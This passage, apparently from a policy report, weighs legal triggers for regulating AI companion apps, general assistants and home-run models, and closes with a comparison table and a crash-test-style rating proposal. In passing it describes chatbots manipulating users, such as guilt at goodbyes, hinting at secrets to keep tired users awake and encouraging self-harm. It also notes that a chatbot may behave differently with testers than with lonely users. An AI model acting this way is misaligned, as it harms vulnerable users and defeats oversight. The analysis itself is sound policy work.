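Legislators can also target particular features, as the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act does with addictive design. The Brussels Times lists social media, streaming and online games among the services the act would cover, but not companion apps. However, the act's official title, as given by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, refers to business-to-consumer practices in general, and Sibony and colleagues note that its scope is wider than its short name suggests. The act would therefore probably cover a company that sells companionship to consumers.

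Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* (2025) reports that 70% of respondents to the EU's consultation wanted binding rules on addictive design, though the respondents were not a representative sample. Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* (2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law already dealt with these harms.

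A small developer can easily comply with a ban on a feature, since it only has to remove the feature or not build it. But a company can switch to a technique the law does not mention. If the law forbids making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, a reward model may learn to favor messages that make them curious instead.

### Listing companions as high-risk in the EU

A high-risk listing would put the AI Act's heavier duties on the app's maker, however small the model, but it would take new legislation.

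The AI Act classifies these systems by their intended purpose, according to the European Commission's review. A product sold as a virtual girlfriend would clearly qualify, but a general assistant might not, even if millions of people confided in it. A company could try to avoid the listing by calling its companion app a storytelling game.

BEUC's partners at Sciences Po propose stricter duties for more immersive companions. Yet they judged that Replika, the most immersive of the three products they tested, had the best safeguards on self-harm. Adam Raine talked to a general assistant with no animated character or decorated room. Immersion may help predict attachment, but it doesn't reliably predict how a chatbot will respond to someone in danger.

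The listing would probably be the most expensive option for small developers, because much of the paperwork costs about the same whether an app has a thousand users or a million. The 2026 amendment simplifies the documentation for small and mid-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute. Wachter supports such a listing, but most member states have seen no need for it.

Listing companion apps as high-risk under the AI Act could slightly affect models that people run at home. The Act exempts most free and open-source systems but not high-risk ones, so someone who published a ready-made companion program might have duties, though anyone who ran it for themselves would not.

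### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues propose requiring companion providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. They reason that a company gains power over people who come to rely on it, and that the law often places heavier obligations on those who profit from others' reliance. The duty would supplement specific rules, and a company could not meet it just by completing a checklist.

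An open-ended duty is harder to evade than a list of forbidden features. Suppose the company's own tests showed that the companion app kept tired users awake by hinting at a secret. Under an open-ended duty, the company could not defend itself by saying that no rule mentioned hints. The duty would apply to the general assistant in the same way if the law counted it as a companion.

The drawback is that a company with 20 employees would not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable, and it has less money than OpenAI to find out. Fraser and colleagues expect providers to demand clearer limits. They say the UK set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they comply. They consider this a failure, but a small company might prefer such rules.

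"Best interests" is also hard to define for an adult who wants a romantic companion. If the company must discourage the attachment, it overrides the user's choice, but if it only has to give users what they ask for in the moment, the duty adds little. Fraser and colleagues leave a full theory of the duty to later work, but suggest that courts could limit it with familiar ideas such as reasonableness.

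Goutbeek's version is more specific. Chatbots used in emotionally sensitive ways would have to be designed with clinical expertise and refer people to professional care where appropriate. They could not use guilt to keep people talking or present themselves as in love with a user. Companies would also have to plan for closing a companion down and let users take their data elsewhere. These duties would be easier to enforce, but like any list, they might not cover a new technique.

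### Adding psychological harm to frontier duties

Governments could instead keep the compute threshold and require frontier developers to assess and report psychological harm. BEUC's partners want the EU to require reports of large-scale non-physical harms, drawing on California's SB 53, and to protect whistleblowers throughout AI development. Goutbeek wants the EU's safety code to state clearly that harmful manipulation includes an AI system influencing the user it is talking to.

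Under the EU threshold, this change would probably cover the eleven documented incidents that involved ChatGPT or Gemini, but not the four that involved Replika, Chai and Character.AI. Under the US threshold, it would cover fewer, because GPT-4o's estimated training compute is well below 10²⁶ FLOP. If California only added psychological harm to SB 53, the duties would still not apply to the model involved in Adam Raine's case, the Connecticut killing and the lawsuit over a stalker's false psychological reports.

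A duty to report "large-scale" harm could cover a million emotionally attached users but not the death of one teenager. In the EU, a systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced models, so psychological harm would need an exception.

Small developers would have no compliance costs, and large ones already have much of the necessary data. But a large developer could avoid the duty by running its companions on a smaller model, as Meta has done to save money. To prevent this, the law could apply to every chatbot offered by a company that has trained a frontier model.

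### Sites that distribute models

The home model needs a different approach. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise legislators to identify the precise harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, and warn that rules further upstream are blunter. For the companion app, that actor is usually the app's maker, who writes the character's instructions and chooses what to reward. For the home model, it may be the site where the man downloads it.

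Australia already places duties on sites that distribute AI models. Fraser and colleagues explain that its code covers Hugging Face, GitHub and Microsoft's Azure marketplace. These sites must give the public a way to complain, report to the regulator, and enforce terms that require customers to follow Australian law and the code. The researchers read "customers" to include both those who publish models and those who build products from them.

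A site can remove or refuse to distribute a character designed to encourage self-harm. But it cannot see what the man says to a copy on his laptop, and he can get a removed model from someone else. The Australian code deals with harmful content, so it would not stop a site from distributing a character that was merely very clingy.

### Combining the triggers

| Trigger | Companion app | General assistant | Home model | Cost to small developers | Likely way around it |
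|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁴ FLOP | The model, but not necessarily the app's maker | Yes | No | High for those who train models | Fine-tuning someone else's model |
| More than 100,000 monthly users | Yes | Yes | No | None until the app grows | Splitting users among apps |
| Revenue above $500 million | Unlikely | Yes, for the largest companies | No | None | Growing on investors' money |
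| Function or design | Yes | Yes, if the definition includes general assistants | Perhaps the publisher | Low for banned features, higher for monitoring | Using a technique not on the list |
| EU high-risk listing | Yes | Doubtful | Perhaps the publisher | High | Stating a different purpose |
| General duty of care | Yes | Yes, if the law counts it as a companion | Perhaps the publisher | Uncertain | Few ways around it, but proof is difficult |
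| Psychological harm added to frontier duties | No | Yes | No | None | Using a smaller model |
| Duties on distribution sites | No, if the company already has the model | No | Partly | Low | Downloading from elsewhere |

A rule based on what a system does, with no minimum size, would cover both companion apps and general assistants. Its basic duties could be inexpensive to meet: a working protocol for suicidal users, no pressure on people who want to leave, and a simple test before release, like the one by Brewster and colleagues.

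The expensive duties, such as independent audits and long-term monitoring, could start once a company's products together reach a certain number of users. Revenue is a weaker trigger, because a company can become popular long before it earns much. Developers of frontier models could have to report psychological harm from all their chatbots. A general duty of care could cover techniques that regulators did not anticipate when writing the specific rules, though it would create some uncertainty for small firms.

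Each of these rules depends on someone finding out how chatbots behave in private. To help, Goutbeek proposes a body modelled on Euro NCAP, an independent organisation that crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but demand for the Rover 100 collapsed after it received one star in 1997, and the manufacturer stopped making it. Later research found that the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

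Companion apps are harder to rate than cars because an app like Chai changes its models constantly, while a car stays much the same after the test. A chatbot may also treat a lonely user differently from a tester. A useful rating would need frequent tests and long conversations, including some with simulated users who show signs of loneliness or distress.

Distribution sites could display the ratings beside downloadable characters, so the man could see before he started whether the girlfriend character he had chosen tended to encourage self-harm. If he ignored the rating or changed the model, neither the site nor a regulator would know.
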